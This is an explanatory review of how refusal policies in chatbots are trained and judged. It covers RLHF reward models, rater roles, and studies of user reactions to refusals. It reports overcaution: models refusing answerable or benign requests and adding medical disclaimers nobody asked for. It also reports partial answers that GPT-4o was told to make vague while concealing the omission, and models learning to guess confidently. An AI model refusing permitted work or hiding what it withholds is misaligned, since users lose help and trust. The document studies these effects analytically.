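# Reading about an AI refusal and being refused: which judgments should train refusal policies

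## What signals can a refusal policy be trained on?

An AI refusal is a response in which an AI system declines all or part of a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse for many reasons, from a missing tool to the risk that an answer would help somebody commit a crime. A system's refusal policy is the pattern of what it declines and how it words its refusals. Developers shape that policy in training by showing the model examples of good responses and rewarding it for responses that a judge preferred. The judge may be a hired rater who reads the exchange afterwards, the user who took part in it, or another AI model. These judges know different things and can disagree, so the developer's choice of judges partly determines the policy.

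### One refusal and the people who could rate it

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is a nurse and asks for the lethal dose of a common painkiller, and the chatbot refuses. Such questions are a real problem for developers because the same words can come from a nurse or from someone in despair, and the person asking may give no hint of why they want to know. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how language models handle mental health crises, treats questions about lethal doses of common medicines as typical high-risk requests.

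A reader here is someone who judges another person's exchange with an AI from a transcript, description or video. With only that record, he can't check whether the user is a nurse, for example, and neither could the chatbot. So when he judges whether the refusal was a good response, he is judging something like a rule, namely whether declining is a sensible way to treat this message given everyone who might send it.

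A role-player is a study participant who rates a response to an assigned request while pretending to have made the request himself. For example, the experimenter tells him that he is a nurse who needs a particular figure, then shows him the chatbot's response. He doesn't doubt that the nurse is honest, because the experimenter has stipulated it. But he has no patient waiting and loses nothing when the chatbot declines, so he is rating how annoying he thinks the refusal would be.

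The nurse is the recipient, the person whose request the AI refused (or, in other cases, carried out). She knows who she is, why she wants the figure, and how quickly she could find it in a reference book. She also knows how it feels to have a machine treat her as a suspect. She doesn't know who else sent the same message that day, and she has no particular reason to think about them when she presses the thumbs-down button, so her rating reflects whether the chatbot helped her.

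Judgments could also come from affected third parties, people outside the conversation whom the answer could harm or help. One might be the patient whose overdose the nurse is trying to assess, or the child of another user who typed the same words but was not a nurse. These people would be rating what happened next, and they usually have no transcript to read and no way to submit a rating. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, a position paper about robots and other autonomous systems, point out that bystanders cannot consent to a risk or override it as the person giving the command can. They would therefore let a user override a refusal that protects only the user, but not one that protects the people nearby. This rule is hard to apply to the nurse's case because the chatbot can't tell whether its refusal protects only the user or someone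 else.

### Role, exposure and timing

The contrast between the reader and the nurse combines two differences. The role gap is the difference in judgment that comes from whose request it was, and the exposure gap is the difference between imagining or reading about an event and living through it. Combining role and exposure gives four positions.

| | Described or imagined | Lived through |
|---|---|---|
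| **Own request** | A nurse who imagines asking and getting a refusal; a role-player, who borrows the request, comes close | The nurse at her keyboard |
| **Someone else's request** | A reader with the transcript | A colleague at her shoulder as the refusal appears; a patient who bears the consequences |

The rows differ in role and the columns differ in exposure, so the reader and the nurse, who sit on a diagonal, differ in both. Suppose the nurse gives the refusal 2 out of 7 and the reader gives it 5. The three-point gap might come entirely from role or entirely from exposure, or it might be a large effect of one partly cancelled by a smaller, opposite effect of the other. To find out, a researcher needs a rating from one of the other two cells, such as the colleague's.

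Much of the evidence that insiders and outsiders disagree comes from comparing people who both produced a text and went through the experience behind it with people who did neither. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found that users' satisfaction with their own search dialogues differed considerably from outside annotators' ratings of the same dialogues. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that when people or language models labeled the emotion in someone else's text, they often missed what the writer reported feeling. These results are good reason to expect a gap over refusals, but they don't show which of the two differences causes it.

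Real studies don't always fit into one cell, either. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 answers from what looked like a live AI system. Participants clicked an arrow and watched each answer appear as if someone were typing it, but the researchers had chosen the questions and generated all the answers beforehand. The participants did experience the refusals, in a way, but none of them had asked a question of their own that they wanted answered, so their ratings belong closer to the colleague's than to the nurse's.

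Timing is a third difference, and it applies in every cell. People give immediate ratings during or just after an exchange, and delayed ratings once they know its consequences. The nurse may be furious at 3 a.m. but indifferent by breakfast because she has rung the pharmacist, or she may be angrier by then if the delay mattered. A reader's view can also change if he learns what happened to the patient.

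Some evidence suggests that this matters, though it comes from cases where the AI complied. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs or leading the user to act against their own values. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, exchanges with a moderate or severe risk got thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline. Yet some users who had sent AI-drafted messages later wrote that they regretted it. Privacy rules limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not follow one person from the thumbs-up to the regret. Still, a thumbs-up button mostly records a user's first reaction, and Sharma and colleagues note that most preference datasets also capture short-term judgments.

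### Kinds and forms of refusal

"Refusal" covers several things that people have reason to judge differently, and one way they differ is in their grounds. A chatbot may decline because it can't do the task (it has no access to the user's calendar), because it doesn't know the answer, or because it treats the request as harmful or wrong. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals into the two kinds in its title, and then into 16 narrower categories. Inability and ignorance are both "cannot". The nurse's refusal is a "should not", and it is the only one of the three that implies anything about her.

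The same paper separates whether a response refused from whether the request should have been refused. People can more or less settle the first question by reading, and the researchers labelled over 8,600 examples this way, with a single annotator for most of them. They set the second aside because it depends on ethical, legal and cultural judgments. Developers training a model can't do the same, because the examples and ratings they supply teach it an implicit answer.

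Studies of one kind of refusal are often used as evidence about another. The refusals that Nahar and colleagues tested were all for lack of knowledge. When the AI gave a reason, it was that it had found too little information or conflicting information. Yet the paper discusses earlier research on ethics-based refusals alongside research on models that don't know the answer. The refusal rate in the study's high-refusal condition, 4 in 18, is also based on a benchmark figure for how often a model turned down benign prompts. This isn't a mistake, since Nahar and colleagues are open about what they tested. But a person's dislike of hearing "I couldn't find enough information" about a point of law is not evidence of how the nurse feels.

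"Over-refusal" also has two meanings. It means refusing a request that the system could have met without significant harm. Nahar and colleagues also use the word when a model avoids a question it could have answered correctly, and they cite a test in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 wrongly refused 56.77% of answerable questions. Researchers can check those refusals against an answer key, but the nurse's case doesn't have one. If she is the only person who counts, and she is telling the truth, the chatbot over-refused. If the relevant group is everyone who sends the same words, somebody has to weigh the honest askers against the others, and calling the refusal an over-refusal is a judgment rather than something a researcher can count.

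The other distinction is about form. The chatbot could turn the nurse down in several ways:

- A flat refusal says that it can't help with that, and stops.
- An explained refusal adds a reason, for instance that the figure could help someone hurt themselves.
- A redirecting refusal points her to a poison information service, or offers help with something else.
- Partial compliance gives general, safe information (why an overdose is dangerous, which symptoms need urgent care) while withholding the number.

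Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, measured how common different forms of refusal are. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and had another language model sort the 3,200 responses, after checking its labels against human ones on 100 examples. In 77% of cases the model returned a message that did not comply. Of those messages, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the system's own rules and only 1% claimed inability. A message could have several features at once, and 55% offered an alternative or a change of topic, while 39% supplied some safer help.

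Studies can differ in what they call partial compliance. Li and colleagues count a response as partial compliance only if it delivers a recognisable part of what the user asked for, and just 4% of responses did. They would usually classify general safety advice without the requested figure as a refusal with an "executed alternative". So researchers can test nearly the same text in two studies and report in one that people liked partial compliance and in the other that people liked a certain style of refusal.

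The form of refusals also changes over time. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models in that sample, those from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 in 4% or fewer, so a rating of a refusal from 2024 is very often also a rating of an apology. The form also depends on the training examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 examples from one safety-training dataset and found that most of the refusals declined first and then gave a rationale, so a model trained on them would learn to explain its refusals.

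Experiments can show how people react to each of these forms. But first we need to explain how anyone's reaction influences a model's training.

### From a judgment to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate responses that people had written, then trained it further using human judgments.

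A refusal policy can be trained on comparisons between responses. For the nurse's message, a judge sees response A (a refusal) and response B (an answer with the figure) and picks the better one. OpenAI's labelers, a team of about 40 contractors, ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 such pairs per prompt.

**Fitting a reward model.** A reward model is a model trained on these judgments to score responses. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from their match results:

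P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Only the difference matters, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains: adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the choices that the judges actually made come out as probable as possible. (Formally, it minimises the average of −log P over the preferred responses.)

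If 70% of judges prefer the refusal, solving the formula for the score difference gives rA − rB = ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. If the judges were instead nurses, and only 30% preferred the refusal, the difference would be about −0.85. An equal mix of the two groups would give a difference of zero, which represents neither group's preference.

**Training towards higher scores.** The chatbot now writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score, with a weight of 0.02, that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point. They did this to keep it from learning to write nonsense that scores highly.

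When the judges split 70–30 in favour of refusing, training pushes the chatbot towards refusing almost every time, not 70% of the time. If training found the exact optimum of score minus penalty, it would multiply the chatbot's initial odds of refusing rather than answering by exp(0.85/0.02), a number with 19 digits. Real training runs stop well short of that optimum, but they push in the same direction. With the nurses as judges, training pushes just as hard towards answering. The choice of judges therefore matters a great deal, even when the groups differ only moderately.

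The formula has no term for who the judge was, what they knew, when they chose, or how much they cared. A reader's mild preference and the nurse's fury each count as one comparison. A figure of 70% could mean that seven judges in ten are sure of their view, or that all ten are torn. Splits of this size are common. The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

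Those labelers were readers whom OpenAI asked to infer what the user had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, because the labelers hadn't written the prompts, their guesses could differ from what the user intended. For a while the labelers also marked whether an output was potentially harmful. The researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. An affected third party would be able to report that use.

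Instructions can change the training signal even when the judges stay the same. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The nurse probably gets her figure under the first instruction and probably doesn't under the second. For borderline cases, the evaluation guidelines told labelers to ask which output they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help them with the task. Labelers who do this are imagining themselves as the user instead of judging as readers, and the resulting data doesn't record the switch.

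The reward model also has to score prompts that no judge ever saw, so a verdict on the nurse's request affects the scores for similar requests. Ouyang and colleagues, who were considering training models to refuse some instructions, warned that the models might over-generalise and refuse innocuous ones.

### Written principles and AI judges

Human comparisons are no longer the only training signal, and in many pipelines they no longer make up most of it. Developers now write down how a model should behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. Developers can then have an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares responses in place of a person, apply the written principles to thousands of cases. They do this in large part because it costs less. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning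 from Human Feedback* estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and one from an AI judge less than a cent. It describes human data as noisy but not very biased, and AI data as biased but not very noisy, and adds that AI feedback has not fully replaced people. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that human feedback still plays a central role.

Judgments about harm were among the first to shift from people to language models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's early work on the method, a language model labeled responses for harmlessness while people continued to label them for helpfulness. An LLM judge normally works from the text of the exchange, so it belongs in the reader's cell of the table. Unlike the nurse, it has no patient waiting, and it can't check the nurse's claim.

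This still leaves the question of whose judgment counts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that with AI labels, the trained model's preferences trace back to whatever did the labelling rather than to a sample of people. People still chose the principles behind the labelling, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether such choices always express considered values, since people readily endorse abstract principles they have never thought about. Almost anyone will agree that an AI should respect autonomy and avoid harm, but those two principles conflict in the nurse's request, and agreeing to both doesn't settle whether she should get her answer.

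## How do people react when a chatbot refuses them?

In experiments, people rate refusals badly, and some wordings much worse than others. But most participants were rating a chatbot's response to a question that researchers had written, so they lost nothing when the chatbot declined. Evidence from people who were themselves refused comes mostly from a handful of interviews, apart from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter their own prompts and pick the better of two answers. The experiments can show which refusals people dislike most, but they are much weaker evidence of how a refusal would affect the nurse, who has a patient waiting.

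### When the chatbot doesn't know the answer

The experiment by Nahar and colleagues compared refusals with correct and false answers. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and included what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot and whether lawyers can lie on a client's behalf. One group saw nine correct answers, nine false ones and no refusals. Each of the other four groups saw either two or four refusals among its 18 responses, with or without a reason.

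Participants rated their satisfaction with correct answers at about 3.8 out of 5, with false answers at about 3.0, and with refusals between 1.2 and 1.9. They could partly tell correct answers from false ones, rating the accuracy of correct answers at about 3.9 and of false answers at about 3.1. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on ratings like these could learn to guess when it is unsure. In their example, a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 may suspect that "State College" is wrong and still prefer it to an admission of ignorance.

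The warning is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that people prefer falsehoods to refusals. Nobody told the participants which answers were false, and a score of 3.1 out of 5 suggests that they thought those answers had a fair chance of being right, which gives an answer some value. After the 18 answers, participants also rated their agreement that they would rather get some answer from an AI system than none. The average was 3.03, about the middle of the scale, so they didn't endorse guessing as a general policy.

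The set-up probably pushed the refusal scores down as well. Participants read in the instructions that the study was about how well people can judge the accuracy of AI-generated text, and learned only at the end that it was about refusals. A refusal gave them nothing to judge, but they still had to rate how satisfied they were with "the AI's answer". Unexplained refusals averaged 1.23 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least three-quarters of those ratings were the lowest possible score. Participants may have been annoyed, or they may just have given the obvious rating to an answer that didn't exist.

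**Explanations and frequency.** When refusals were rare (two in 18), adding a short reason (too little information, or conflicting information) raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were frequent (four in 18), adding a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for refusing too often.

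Repetition is another possible explanation. The rare-refusal group read each of the two reasons once, while the frequent-refusal group read each twice, in nearly the same words. A reason may look like boilerplate the second time. The experiment can't separate the effect of this repetition from the effect of the number of refusals. If frequency is the problem, the developer has to make the chatbot refuse less, but more specific reasons might be enough if the problem is repetition.

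The experiment also can't show whether unexplained refusals become more annoying with repetition. They scored the same in both groups, but so close to the bottom of the scale that they could hardly have scored lower.

At the end, participants rated the AI system as a whole on 13 items, including competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. Refusals made no detectable difference to these ratings. The system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.28. A developer who collected only ratings of single answers would therefore conclude that refusals are very unpopular, while one who asked about the whole system would find that they had little or no effect. But the participants didn't need any of the answers, and the ratings of the whole system in particular might have been different if a refusal had seriously inconvenienced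 someone.

The main exception was people with a high need for cognitive closure, who strongly dislike ambiguity and unsettled questions. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did, and they were worse at telling correct answers from false ones. A model tuned to please them would guess most often for the people least able to notice a bad guess. Nahar and colleagues advise against lowering the standard for answering to suit this group.

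### Which wording do people prefer?

Refusals on grounds of harm or policy raise a different problem, because the chatbot may have the information and still withhold it. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, one on requests that a chatbot was technically unable to meet and one on requests that its policies ruled out. The studies compared four styles of denial: baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. Participants found the baseline, a brief denial with no reason, more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style. The studies varied the style of the denial, so the results concern its wording and not how going without an answer affects people.

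*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapted three response types from that work and gave participants a role to play. Each of 480 people used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. For each chatbot, the participant picked two topics from a list of five, and the interface supplied a question and a motive for asking it. For example, a participant might ask how to make fire without matches, either as a camper learning survival skills (the harmless version) or as a criminal who might need to burn evidence (the harmful version). The participant then saw a response that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it on several seven-point scales. Each person rated eight responses, for a total of 3,840.

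These participants were role-playing. Choosing a topic may have given them a little interest in the answer, but they had no practical use for it. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge they couldn't confirm that people stayed in role.

Full answers scored 5.5 out of 7 for satisfaction. Flat refusals scored 3.5 points lower, redirections and explained refusals each about 2.7 lower, and partial compliance 1.4 lower. Redirection, which Wester's participants appreciated, was no more satisfying here than an explained refusal, and people rated it as less transparent.

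The paper's main result is that partial compliance cuts negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusal. That figure compares how much each response increases negative perceptions relative to a full answer. Frustration averaged 2.3 after a full answer, 3.4 after partial compliance and 5.2 after a flat refusal. Partial compliance therefore reduced the increase in frustration by about 60% and the total frustration score by about a third.

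GPT-4o was told to write partly compliant responses that appeared cooperative but were deliberately vague, and not to say that it was leaving anything out. Participants nevertheless rated these responses 4.4 out of 7 for transparency, slightly higher than the 4.3 they gave to refusals that stated a reason. They didn't have to act on the information, so they had little reason to notice what was missing. Someone who had to light a fire without matches would find out fairly soon. The nurse would notice at once, because she asked for a number and the response wouldn't contain one.

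Partial compliance may still be reasonable, since a chatbot can give general information and say openly that it is withholding the dose. But Zheng and colleagues didn't test that version, and it might lose some of the advantage.

### Does the asker's motive matter?

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that the user's motive barely affects how people perceive a response. If that were true of real users, developers could choose one good style of refusal and worry less about whether the person asking was honest.

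Their main evidence is a regression in which motive explained almost none of the variation in satisfaction. But it also controlled for participants' views on how far the chatbot should have complied, given the stated motive, and on how well the response matched expectations. Motive would affect satisfaction largely by changing those views, so controlling for them leaves little for motive to explain.

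Averaging hides the effect too. A good motive should make a full answer seem better and a refusal seem worse, and these effects partly cancel when an analysis lumps the responses together. A later regression in the paper lets the effect of motive differ by response type. Adding up the published coefficients gives approximately these averages, out of 7:

| Response | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, harmful motive | Ethical appropriateness, harmless motive | Ethical appropriateness, harmful motive |
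|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Motive made little difference to how people rated partial compliance, but people with a harmless motive rated flat refusals about a point less appropriate and 0.7 points less satisfying than others did. This is roughly what we would expect if people mind a refusal more when they think they deserved an answer.

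Zheng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from this regression, that people with harmful motives react more negatively to refusals. They rely on the coefficients for particular combinations of motive and response type. However, the regression also has a term for whether the response suited the motive (a refusal for a harmful one, a full answer for a harmless one), and motive and response type completely determine that term. The same effect can therefore be divided among the coefficients in infinitely many ways. The choice of division changes the individual coefficients but not the totals in the table.

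The totals have their own weakness because the refusal scores for the two motives come from different people. In half of the design, the chatbots answered every harmless request and refused every harmful one, and in the other half they did the reverse. So a participant whose harmless requests were refused also watched the chatbots help with harmful ones, such as gathering family information for blackmail. That might annoy anyone, which could account for part of the gap.

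Even a well-measured null result would be weak evidence about people with real motives. Someone pretending to plan a fraud doesn't want the money, and someone pretending to be a notary doesn't feel accused when a chatbot treats her as an identity thief. The questions were also extremely mild. One was "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", and the harmful purpose was to write a misleading advertisement. Refusing to answer such a question looks silly whatever the asker has in mind. The nurse's question is different because a stranger could see why a chatbot might refuse it, and because the refusal puts her honesty in doubt.

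People playing a user with a harmful aim still rated full answers 5.4 out of 7 for satisfaction. If real users with harmful aims rate answers similarly, training on recipients' satisfaction will reward the model for helping them.

### How reward models scored the same kinds of response

Zheng and colleagues also had six automated judges score the five kinds of response. Five were reward models widely used in training, and the sixth was GPT-4o, instructed to score each response from −3 to 3. The judges received each question with no motive, with a harmless one, and with a harmful one. Some of the questions were innocuous, like those in the user study. Another 440 came from CASE-Bench, a collection of requests that look harmful until one learns the context.

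On the innocuous questions, most judges switched from favouring full answers and partial compliance to favouring flat and explained refusals when the motive was harmful. They agreed less on the CASE-Bench requests, where two reward models ranked the full answer first regardless of motive. Partial compliance was often the lowest-ranked of the four refusal types, and several judges ranked flat refusal first when the motive was harmful. Human participants had ranked partial compliance above flat refusal.

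Zheng and colleagues see this as a conflict between reward models and users. They also think it helps explain why chatbots rarely comply partially, and this explanation is plausible. When they gave nine language models requests with harmful motives, partial compliance was the least common type of refusal.

But the reward models' scores aren't necessarily the mistaken ones. Participants rated how a response felt to the person asking, while a reward model scores general quality, which may include the risk to other people. It may also penalize vagueness, and these partial answers were deliberately vague. No human readers scored the same responses, so the study can't show whether the disagreement is between people and models or between recipients and readers. Training reward models to match the participants' ratings would also reproduce the participants' preference for giving full answers to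 people with harmful aims.

### Refusals during mental health conversations

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) spoke to people whom a chatbot had refused when they wanted help. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They define a refusal as any failure to engage with a request in a way that meets the user's expectations in context, so a gentle change of subject can count.

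The survey scores are only indirect evidence of how people react to being refused. Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused while seeking support. To get scores from everyone, Tang and colleagues gave the users short scenarios based on news reports and Reddit posts, and asked them to rate how harmful or helpful each refusal would be on a seven-point scale. The users were therefore rating refusals they had read about, although some had experienced something similar.

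Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. This small gap is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence of a real difference because the groups were small, their scores varied widely, and they judged different refusals. Users got scenarios that matched their own kind of use, while professionals got theirs at random. Together, the two groups expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the short-term ones (3.49), but nobody followed up to check this prediction of how somebody would feel later.

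The interviews are more informative because the users described refusals that had happened to them. Tang and colleagues divide these experiences into five phases.

One user had read newspaper articles about people who talked to chatbots as characters, and had come to think of ChatGPT as a kind of friend. When it declined to discuss something, he was angry with it as he would be with a friend. The professionals thought such expectations didn't fit what the systems could do. Both groups wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a sensitive conversation began.

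One user mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice, which he hadn't asked for. He no longer felt that it was on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. Professionals said that a clinician would look for the need behind a request. One of them, discussing a refusal to say where to find methamphetamine, could see why an AI would disengage, but in her own practice she would ask what the person was hoping to get from the drug.

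Users described flat refusals as shaming, but one came to prefer them to soft refusals because she could recognise them. She said soft refusals may feel gentler to newcomers but are "camouflage" for regular users, and that they made it harder for her to know when the system had stopped engaging with her. This is only one person's opinion, but it is a reason to be cautious about the popularity of partial compliance in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Each participant saw a single partly compliant response and so had no chance to learn the pattern.

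Many refusals end by recommending professional help, and professionals and users differed most over these referrals. Professionals generally supported them because they couldn't predict how a distressed person would react to anything else the chatbot said. They knew referrals had drawbacks, and one said that merely giving a crisis number could make people feel that the AI was hanging up on them. Users judged a referral by whether they could use it. One worried that calling a crisis line might bring the police to her door. The man who had talked about alcohol said that he already knew he could see a doctor, and found the advice infantilising.

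Some users later accepted the refusal, and others looked for a different chatbot. Professionals pointed out that a therapist who upsets a client, for example by reporting a suicide risk, can work to repair the relationship afterwards, but they doubted that a chatbot could.

The professionals disliked many details of the refusals, and like the users, they wanted chatbots to find out more about what a person meant or needed. The two groups disagreed mostly about what a chatbot should do when it can't be sure. Professionals thought about the worst outcome for anyone who might be having that conversation, while users thought about the help actually available to them. But the professionals also had clinical training and a duty of care, and they were discussing scenarios instead of recalling refusals they had received, so the contrast between the groups combines differences in role, exposure and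 expertise. The interviewees had also volunteered, so people with a memorable experience to report were probably overrepresented.

### People who leave and people who change their minds

One user in the study by Tang and colleagues switched to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused her, saying that Gemini could at least guide her somehow. ChatGPT's developer may never get a rating from users who leave as she did. If the people who mind refusals most are also the most likely to leave, the ratings it does get will make refusals look more acceptable than they are. No study described here measured how many people leave after a refusal.

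Conversation logs could help, because they contain real requests. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Of 450 conversations the researchers labelled, 138 (about 31%) contained a sentence such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access to". These were statements about the chatbot's abilities, and some of the justifications were wrong. Researchers could look at what each user did next, such as whether they rephrased the request or took up an alternative. But a log ends the same way whether the user gave up, went to a competitor or solved the problem, so researchers would have to ask the user which of these happened.

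Changes of mind would bias the ratings in the other direction. The user who had been angry with ChatGPT for cutting off their conversation later said it had been right to tell him to seek help, and he wished he had listened earlier. He also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another user came to see a refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help. A rating taken at the moment of refusal would have recorded the first user's anger but not his later approval. A single later score might not capture both of the second user's reactions.

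Researchers have already followed up with people to see whether they took an AI's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK and questioned them again two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice.

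A study of refusals could use the same timetable. Participants would bring their own requests, the chatbot would refuse some at random, and the researchers would ask for a rating immediately and again a few weeks later. In the second questionnaire, they could also ask whether participants had found the answer elsewhere and whether they still used the chatbot. The study would have to be limited to low-stakes requests, since no ethics board should let researchers refuse help at random to someone in a crisis.

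## Do readers and users rate the same conversation alike?

When researchers had readers and users judge the same ordinary chatbot conversations, the two groups mostly preferred the same answers. The only direct comparison found for refusals used language models as the readers. The models were more lenient than users towards refusals on ethical grounds, though the gap was smaller than the headline figures suggest.

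### How Chatbot Arena users voted

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed users' votes on 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The voters didn't know which models had written the answers, and each conversation had a single prompt.

Pasch first labelled 3,500 responses by hand. A response that declined the task counted as a refusal, even if it suggested an alternative, and one that attempted the task with a caveat counted as a disclaimer. Either could be ethical (citing harm, law or morality) or technical (citing the model's own limits). Everything else was a normal response. Pasch then trained a small language model on these labels and used it to classify the whole dataset. The model matched the hand labels on 88% of the examples held back for testing.

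Normal responses won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against normal responses, ethical disclaimers won 27% of the time, technical refusals 13% and ethical refusals 4%, so users minded a disclaimer much less than a refusal.

Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because they seem to pass judgment on the user. That may be right, but ethical refusals also respond to different prompts than refusals from inability do. If one model says it can't look up today's gold price, the other may offer an invented price, which is little use. But the other model may well supply a rude joke that the first declined to write. Ethical refusals could therefore lose more often because the competing answer is better, even if nobody feels judged.

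Users also seemed more forgiving when the prompt was clearly harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Refusals won 11% of comparisons and lost 43% on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on the rest. But a second model is also more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, so some of the apparent tolerance may come from users choosing between two refusals. These figures don't adjust for that.

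Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tried to control for differences between prompts. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used chat logs from 15 models to compare what users did next in the two cases. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and chat log with enough data, a refusal had a clear effect, making users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect, though one had a positive estimate, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying the refused request. So refusals do make some users leave the conversation, but a user who stays isn't necessarily satisfied.

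### Are Arena voters really recipients?

Arena voters are recipients because they wrote the prompts themselves. But according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the site, its users are probably mainly hobbyists and researchers who are keen to try new models. Someone who asks about a lethal dose to see how two chatbots handle it doesn't need the answer to treat a patient.

Even a sincere user on Arena may still get an answer when one model refuses, because the other model may supply it. If the nurse used Arena, she might vote against the refusal while having the figure she needed from the other model. Seeing that answer probably makes the refusal look worse, but it also spares her the consequences of being refused. Arena votes could therefore overstate or understate how much people mind being refused in ordinary use.

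Users in an ordinary chat have no second answer to compare with. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) checked whether refusals led to negative feedback in two public collections of such chats, and found about the same refusal rate in the negative-feedback, positive-feedback and random samples. But refusals made up only about 2.5% of responses in one collection and under 1% in the other. A sample of 1,000 responses would contain about 25 refusals at most, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

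### What LLM judges made of the same refusals

In a companion study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the Arena comparisons to two LLM judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Each judge saw the prompt and both answers, then picked the better one or declared a tie. The table gives the percentage of wins, losses and ties for three kinds of response.

| | Users (win / loss / tie) | GPT-4o (win / loss / tie) | Llama 3 70B (win / loss / tie) |
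|---|---|---|---|
| Normal response | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |

Pasch emphasises that ethical refusals won nearly four times as often when GPT-4o judged them as when users did. This ratio exaggerates the disagreement, because the LLM judges gave far fewer ties for every kind of response. Ethical refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o (50%) as with users (51%), and more often with Llama (58%).

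A rough calculation can separate leniency from a tendency to declare fewer ties. If GPT-4o had agreed with the users except for splitting some of their ties evenly between wins and losses for the refusal, ethical refusals would have won 19% of the time and lost 62%. They actually won 31% and lost 50%, so tie-breaking leaves about 12 points of extra wins unexplained. For Llama, it leaves about 6 points unexplained. For technical refusals, the same calculation predicts a win rate of 28 or 29% with GPT-4o, close to the actual 27%, and 31% with Llama, where the actual rate was 24%.

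Both LLM judges rated ethical refusals more favourably than users did, but neither did so for technical refusals. Users preferred technical refusals to ethical ones, while both judges gave ethical refusals the higher win rate.

Pasch's explanation is that safety training taught the judges to reward responses that cite ethics. This is plausible and fits how the reward models ranked flat refusals above partial compliance, but Pasch couldn't test it without access to the judges' training.

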